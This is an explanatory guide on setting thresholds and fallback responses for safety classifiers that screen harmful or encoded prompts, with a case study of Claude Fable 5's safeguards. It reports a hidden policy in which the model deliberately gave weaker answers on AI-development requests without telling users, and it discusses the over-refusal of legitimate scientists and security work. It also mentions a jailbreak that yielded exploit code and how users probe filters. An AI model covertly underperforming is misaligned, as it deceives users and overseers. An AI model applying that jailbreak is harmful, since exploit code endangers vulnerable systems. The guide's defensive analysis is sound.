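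The miss rates are uncertain too. If the operator tested each policy on a separate set of 100 harmful prompts and found 20 and 30 misses, the 95% range for the difference would be about −2 to 22 percentage points. Decoding might prevent 4 more misses a day than checking answers, or none. Testing several hundred prompts, or using the same prompts for both policies, would give a more precise estimate.

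Using both policies may be better than using either alone. About 1.2 harmful messages a day would get past both if their misses are independent, and 4 would if every message that gets past the decoder also gets past the answer check. Compared with checking answers alone, adding the decoder would add up to 200 false alarms and prevent between 2 and 4.8 misses. At 200, that is roughly 42 to 100 false alarms for each miss prevented. The operator can narrow this range by recording which test prompts each policy misses.

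### Objections to a single scale of cost

The calculation treats all misses as equally bad, but missing instructions for a biological weapon is much worse than missing an insult. An operator can set separate thresholds for different subjects, for example 20% for insults, where a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.1% for weapons, where a miss is 999 times as bad.

For catastrophic harm, even a separate ratio may be little more than a guess. Suppose a disaster would be as bad as a billion false alarms. If one miss in a million contributed to a disaster, a miss would be 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and in the example the operator should decode and classify. If the figure were one in 100,000, the ratio would be 10,000 and the operator should block everything. Nobody can measure that probability well enough to tell which figure is right. It may be more honest to first set a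 limit on misses for such subjects, based on expert advice and attack tests, and then choose the policy that meets it with the fewest false alarms. The limit still depends on a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, but whoever approves the policy can see that judgement.

Counting messages can also overstate the protection against a determined attacker. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The operator should therefore estimate how many attackers a policy stops as well as how many messages.

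The total number of false alarms doesn't show how they are distributed among users. It is the same whether 200 people each have to rephrase one question or the service refuses one blind person 200 times. The operator can give some false alarms more weight, or set a maximum false-alarm rate for every group, such as 2%. A maximum is easier to explain to the people affected and prevents small gains for millions of users from outweighing the exclusion of a few hundred. It can also create a weakness, because attackers will imitate a group if the service is more lenient with it. For groups that need leniency, a more accurate check is therefore better than a higher threshold, if the operator can afford one.

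Users who leave make it harder to estimate both the harm from false alarms and the harm that blocking prevents. A user may tolerate one refusal but cancel a subscription after the fifth, so false alarms do more harm when they are repeated. A user who moves to a service with weaker safeguards may also misuse that service, in which case the block prevents less harm than the calculation assumes. Operators can look for signs that users are leaving by comparing the shares of flagged and unflagged users who return within a month. They should compare users within the same group, since people who send encoded text may differ from other users anyway.

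### What the EU code asks about filtering

The law gives little guidance on choosing a threshold. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs" as one example of a safety measure, along with training the model to refuse and limiting access to vetted users, but does not require filters. The safeguards a company chooses must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which the code says includes jailbreaking.

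Its approach to risk partly resembles the calculation above. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may do so in words, such as "unlikely" and "high", instead of numbers. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin for people getting around the safeguards. They must also describe each safeguard's limitations in a report to the EU's AI Office.

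The code's measure on safeguards sets no maximum false-alarm rate. The preamble covers legitimate users only in general terms, calling for proportionate measures and encouraging targeted methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". A company could use separate false-alarm rates for biologists to show that it had done this, and could include them among the limitations in its report, though the code does not explicitly require them.

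This chapter covers only providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 of them, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as voluntary and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories. Companies can also comply with the Act in other ways. The Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model is usually outside the chapter, but it can ask the provider which filters already run on its traffic and what their false-alarm rates are.

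## Decide what a flagged user gets

After setting the threshold, the operator must decide what the service does with a flagged message. The service can refuse, ask for plain text, warn the user, send the request to a weaker model (a fallback), hold it for a person to review, or allow more for users whose identity and work the operator has checked.

What a flagged user should get depends mostly on whether the provider can't tell what the user is asking, as with a home-made cipher, or can't tell why, as with a plain-English question about how a virus enters cells.

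| Response | Unreadable input | Readable but risky input |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Suits a narrow service whose users never need encoded text | Suits clearly harmful requests |
| Ask for plain text | Usually the best first response | Pointless, because the guard has already read the request |
| Warn | Little use, because the service can't say what the danger is | Suits minor risks and instructions planted by a third party |
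| Fall back to a weaker model | Works only if that model can read the input | Suits ambiguous requests on dangerous subjects |
| Hold for review | Rarely worth the delay | Suits irreversible actions, such as payments |
| Allow verified users more | Suits malware analysts, who send encoded scripts daily | Suits professionals whose normal work resembles misuse |

If the service asks for plain text, it should remove the encoded version from the conversation. Otherwise an attacker could supply a harmless "translation" while the model still reads the original. If a photograph is unreadable, the service can ask for another.

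A weaker model is safer only if it is less able to give dangerous help or has a good guard of its own. Small models are not safe by default. Pixtral, for example, gave harmful answers to picture requests.

### How a fallback changes the threshold

The earlier threshold rule assumed that a flag stops the request completely. If a flagged request goes to a weaker fallback model instead, a false alarm does less damage because the user still gets an answer. A correct flag also prevents less harm, because the weaker model may still give an attacker some help.

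Suppose, with invented numbers, that a miss costs 1,000 units. Refusing a harmless request costs 10, and sending it to the weaker model costs 1. A harmful request that reaches the weaker model does a tenth of the usual harm, or 100 units. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, the expected costs are:

- Answer normally: 1,000p
- Fall back: (1 − p) + 100p
- Refuse: 10(1 − p)

Answering normally does the least harm when p is below about 0.11%, and refusing does the least harm when p is above about 8.3%. Between those values, the service should fall back. If it could only answer or refuse, it should refuse whenever p is above about 1%. The fallback therefore replaces refusals when p is between about 1% and 8.3%, but it also gives users a weaker answer than they would otherwise have had when p is between about 0.11% and 1%.

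The result depends heavily on how much harm the weaker model does. If it did nine-tenths of the harm instead of one-tenth, no value of p would make the fallback the best choice.

### What Claude Fable 5 flags

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a fallback as its main response to a flag. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic offers only to organisations it has vetted.

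Fable 5's classifiers flag requests for their topic, not for being encoded. At launch, Anthropic listed the topics as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities). A harmless Base64 string should therefore not trigger a flag, although an encoded question about a virus might if the classifier can read it. Fable 5 is an example of how to handle readable but risky requests, but it is little help in deciding how to handle unreadable ones.

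Fable 5 sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes justified flags and counts sessions instead of messages, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It also averages over large differences between users, since Fable 5 initially passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus.

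| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch, with fallback to Opus 4.8 |
| 10 June | Anthropic promises to make a hidden safeguard visible |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends the model |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cybersecurity classifier |
| August | A rewritten biology classifier cuts biology fallbacks by about 85% |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session |
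| 9 November | Fable 5.2, with about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

### The safeguard that users could not see

One of the launch safeguards took effect without notifying users. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable 5 deliberately gave weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Anthropic disclosed this in a 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

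Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

Anthropic apologised the next day and promised that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's reasons for hiding the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough takes time. A hidden one can target requests more narrowly, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

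Someone who sees each flag can probe the filter by changing a request until the flag disappears. Hiding the flag makes this harder, but it also prevents honest users from working around a mistake. A researcher who received deliberately poor advice might conclude that a sound training method didn't work. Users also can't report false alarms they don't know about, so people outside the company can't easily check a claim that false alarms are very rare.

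An operator can reduce the problem by telling users about each flag and its general category while keeping the score and exact trigger secret. For encoded text, an attacker learns little more from a message such as "we could not read part of your message" than from a refusal.

Making the restriction visible did not settle whether Anthropic should restrict AI development requests at all. Willison would have preferred the company to drop the category. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports two reasons for keeping it: Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems, and the company does not want to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States. The first reason is commercial, and an operator that combines commercial and safety rules in one screen should expect users to doubt the safety rules too.

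### The withdrawal and the stricter classifier

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards. Their method got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

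Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this method in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more.

The stricter classifier may have added little protection. In Anthropic's own tests, every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the classifier withheld little that an attacker could not get elsewhere, while programmers who had nothing to do with the Amazon report received more false alarms. The change also helped get the model back into use, which greatly benefited those programmers.

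### How far the false alarms fell

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define allowed and forbidden biology content, consulted experts on the changes, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model across its products. Users should notice this mainly in everyday questions, such as what a blood test result means. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which is now Opus 5.

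The 85% cut applies only to biology fallbacks, so its effect on total fallbacks depends on what people use a product for. Suppose, using invented shares, that biology caused 80% of fallbacks in a general chat application and 8% on a platform for software developers. The cut would reduce total fallbacks by 68% in the chat application but only about 7% on the developer platform. An operator should therefore report the change for each product, or developers may expect a larger improvement than they get.

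The September figure reflects a policy change as well as better detection. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the 60% reduction to a decision to let the model search for vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. The reduction is also measured against the previous safeguards on Fable 5, so part of it may reverse the increase from July.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, for Fable 5.2, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60%, biology blocks by about 40%, and blocks overall by 55%. If these two categories made up nearly all the blocks, cybersecurity must have accounted for about three-quarters of them before the decline, since 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55.

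Anthropic measured all of these reductions itself. It says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, which is essential because any operator can reduce blocks by letting more harmful requests through. The percentages don't show how many of the remaining blocks are wrong.

### Flags caused by something the user did not write

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results, connected services and the model's memory of earlier conversations. Someone who asks for a summary of a downloaded paper can therefore trigger a biology flag without mentioning biology. This coverage makes sense because an attacker could otherwise put a forbidden request in a file.

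It makes a false alarm harder to fix, though. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises users to edit their previous message before retrying, but editing it is unlikely to help if a search result caused the flag. A better notice would identify what caused the flag so that the user could remove it.

One flag can also affect many answers. In Anthropic's applications, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. The flagged content may then trigger another fallback. When developers use fallbacks through the programming interface, the service sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This avoids repeated refusals, but an operator that counts only flags will underestimate how many answers a false alarm affects.

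### Turning the switch off

Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model. This suits someone who needs to know which model wrote an answer, but most people would probably prefer an answer without the extra step.

The programming interface instead returns a refusal by default, with a category and an explanation, and developers have to set up a fallback themselves. They can let Anthropic choose the weaker model or name up to three models for the service to try in order. If the classifier interrupts an answer while it is streaming, the weaker model continues from the text already written, so one answer may come from two models. A marker in the response shows where the model changed, and an application should pass that information on to its users.

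### Who pays for a refusal

Developers may have to pay for a request that Fable 5 refuses. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal before any output is free if the category is cybersecurity or general harm, but Anthropic charges for it if the category is biology, AI development or an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. If the model refuses partway through an answer, the developer pays for the input and the text produced so far, whatever the category.

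Anthropic charges for these refusals so that large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards are more expensive. It charges only in categories where it measures few false alarms. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused biology request with 100,000 tokens of new documents would cost $1. The customer would also pay for the answer from Opus, minus a credit for loading the conversation into another model.

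Whether this is fair depends on what counts as a false positive. In its August article, Anthropic defines one as a flag on content outside the classifier's scope. Professional virology is inside that scope, so a flag that blocks a vaccine researcher's request counts as correct, however harmless the research. The measured false-positive rate in biology could therefore be low even if many of the people refused are legitimate scientists.

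An operator that wants to discourage probing could charge for refused requests only after repeated flags, or limit how many flagged requests an account can send in an hour. A user with one false alarm would then pay nothing. If the operator charges for a refusal and a reviewer finds it was wrong, the operator should refund the charge.

### Anthropic's case for caution

Anthropic's main argument for broad safeguards is that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everybody, by an estimated few weeks or months. With the fallback, programmers and office workers could use the model while the company worked on the classifier.

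The possible harm is also very large. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere. That person can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, because the two often involve the same steps. For example, scientists grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom.

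Anthropic therefore blocks some requests that it believes are harmless but close to dangerous ones, a practice it calls a safety margin. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past a classifier, and the company counts the Amazon method among them. With the margin in place, such a jailbreak exposes only those harmless requests. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release, knowing that this would frustrate users.

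Before launch, outside testers in a reward programme spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. These results support the claim that the safeguards were strong, but they can't show that a smaller margin would have given weaker protection, because Anthropic has not published a comparison of different margins on the same attacks.

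### The critics' case

Security professionals object that the restrictions fall on the people who defend systems. Fable 5.1 still falls back to an Opus model for penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems. Anthropic tells users to expect frequent fallbacks even for routine cybersecurity work. Stating a good purpose may not help, since the Scale study found that claims of authorisation did not reduce refusals. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

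In biology, people complained about restrictions on both trivial questions and serious research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes harmless requests that triggered flags and sessions that stopped mid-task. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that restricting the models' biology abilities to a few organisations slows scientific progress. The August update resolved much of the first complaint, but Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that professional biologists and chemists would still be limited to Opus models until they could join an access programme.

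The critics and the company disagree mainly about how much help attackers would get from Fable 5 that they can't get elsewhere, so these objections don't refute the case for caution. Anthropic's evidence suggests that attackers would get very little extra help from the Amazon method. It also suggests that they would get a lot of extra help with biological weapons, but outsiders can't easily check the tests behind that claim.

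### Why independent testers could not measure the model

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes how the fallback disrupted independent tests of Fable 5. Testers could count a flagged question as a failure, or let Opus 4.8 answer it and publish a score for the two models together. Vals AI, a company that tests models, did both:

| Test | Opus answers flagged questions | Flagged questions count as failures |
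|---|---|---|
| Vals AI's overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall index hardly changed, but on GPQA Diamond the model fell from second place to 94th. The gap of about 38 points consists of questions that Fable 5 declined and Opus answered correctly, so the classifiers must have flagged at least 38% of the set. Because the questions are harmless, this is the clearest independent evidence of how broad the launch safeguards were. The result applies to scientific exam questions, not to ordinary use.

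Neither score measures Fable 5 alone. The first includes another model's answers, and the second counts a block as a lack of knowledge. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks and sometimes switched models partway through. The software recorded the switch in a separate log, so a tester who read only the answers could miss it.

At launch, Anthropic also kept all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate misuse and false alarms. ARC Prize, which maintains a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it would have had to hand over its secret questions. In September, Anthropic began to let eligible business customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without this retention.

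Even a careful result may not be repeatable, because Anthropic can retrain a classifier at any time. A researcher who ran the same biology questions in July and September would probably have got different results from a model with the same name. Testers can limit the confusion by publishing the date, the number of flagged questions, and separate scores for each model. Inspect, a testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), helps by recording refusals separately and letting testers choose the fallback models. Operators could also give each classifier a version number and announce when it changes.

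### Verified access

An operator that can't tell a dangerous request from a professional one can check the person instead. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives security teams models with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, and its Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology. All other safeguards still apply to members of the biology programme, so a verified virologist can't use the account to write malware.

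OpenAI runs a similar programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, which individuals can join by verifying their identity. An identity check is easier for a freelancer than an application that requires an organisation's backing, but it proves less because it confirms someone's name and not their occupation.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model is available to "vetted organizations". A large bank has lawyers and a security department that can complete an application. A volunteer open-source maintainer, a student or a small clinic may have neither, although their need may be just as real. Anthropic also keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. Some security customers that already have an agreement that Anthropic stores nothing can keep that agreement, but a small applicant is less likely to have one.

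Users outside the United States have had further difficulties. When the export controls ended, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a group of US organisations, and in September it offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations while it discussed wider access with the government. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both programmes as recently expanded. A foreign hospital that relies on such access still has to consider that a government order could end it overnight, as one did in June.

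Operators can make verification easier by accepting several kinds of evidence. A security researcher without an employer might show a record of vulnerabilities that companies have confirmed, and a student might have a supervisor vouch for them. Operators should set a deadline for decisions and publish how many applicants they accept, by country and size of organisation.

A provider can also let customers use a model for a specific task without giving them unrestricted access to it. Anthropic's Claude Security product, for example, uses Mythos 5.2 to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs. Help Net Security reports that business customers can use the product without joining the Cyber Verification Program. This gives them much of the defensive benefit of the model.

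For encoded text, verification would mainly help malware analysts. The operator could let their accounts submit encoded scripts that the service would otherwise refuse, while still checking the answers. Verification should expire, because people change jobs and accounts get stolen. It should also never apply to documents the user did not write, because a verified analyst can still upload a file with planted instructions.

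### Let users contest a flag

Anthropic lets users report a wrong block with a feedback button and uses the reports to improve its classifiers. Its help page does not describe an appeal, in which a person would review the decision and tell the user the result. Feedback may be enough for a single fallback, since the user already has an answer, but a user who loses an account or whose work the service blocks every day needs an appeal.

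Users should be able to appeal without resending the flagged content. The notice can include a reference number that lets a reviewer find the request, if the operator has kept the request and the user agrees to the review. The reviewer should see everything the guard was given, including files and search results, and should be able to lift the restriction. Attackers will appeal too, so the reply can name the general category but should not reveal which words triggered the flag.

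Appeals help an operator find groups of users with a shared problem, but the share that succeed is not a false-alarm rate, because most people won't appeal. In the earlier invented example, the service wrongly blocked 370 encoded scripts from malware analysts in one day. If every analyst appealed and each review took five minutes, reviewers would need about 31 hours to clear them. The operator should instead change the rule for the whole group after the first few successful appeals.
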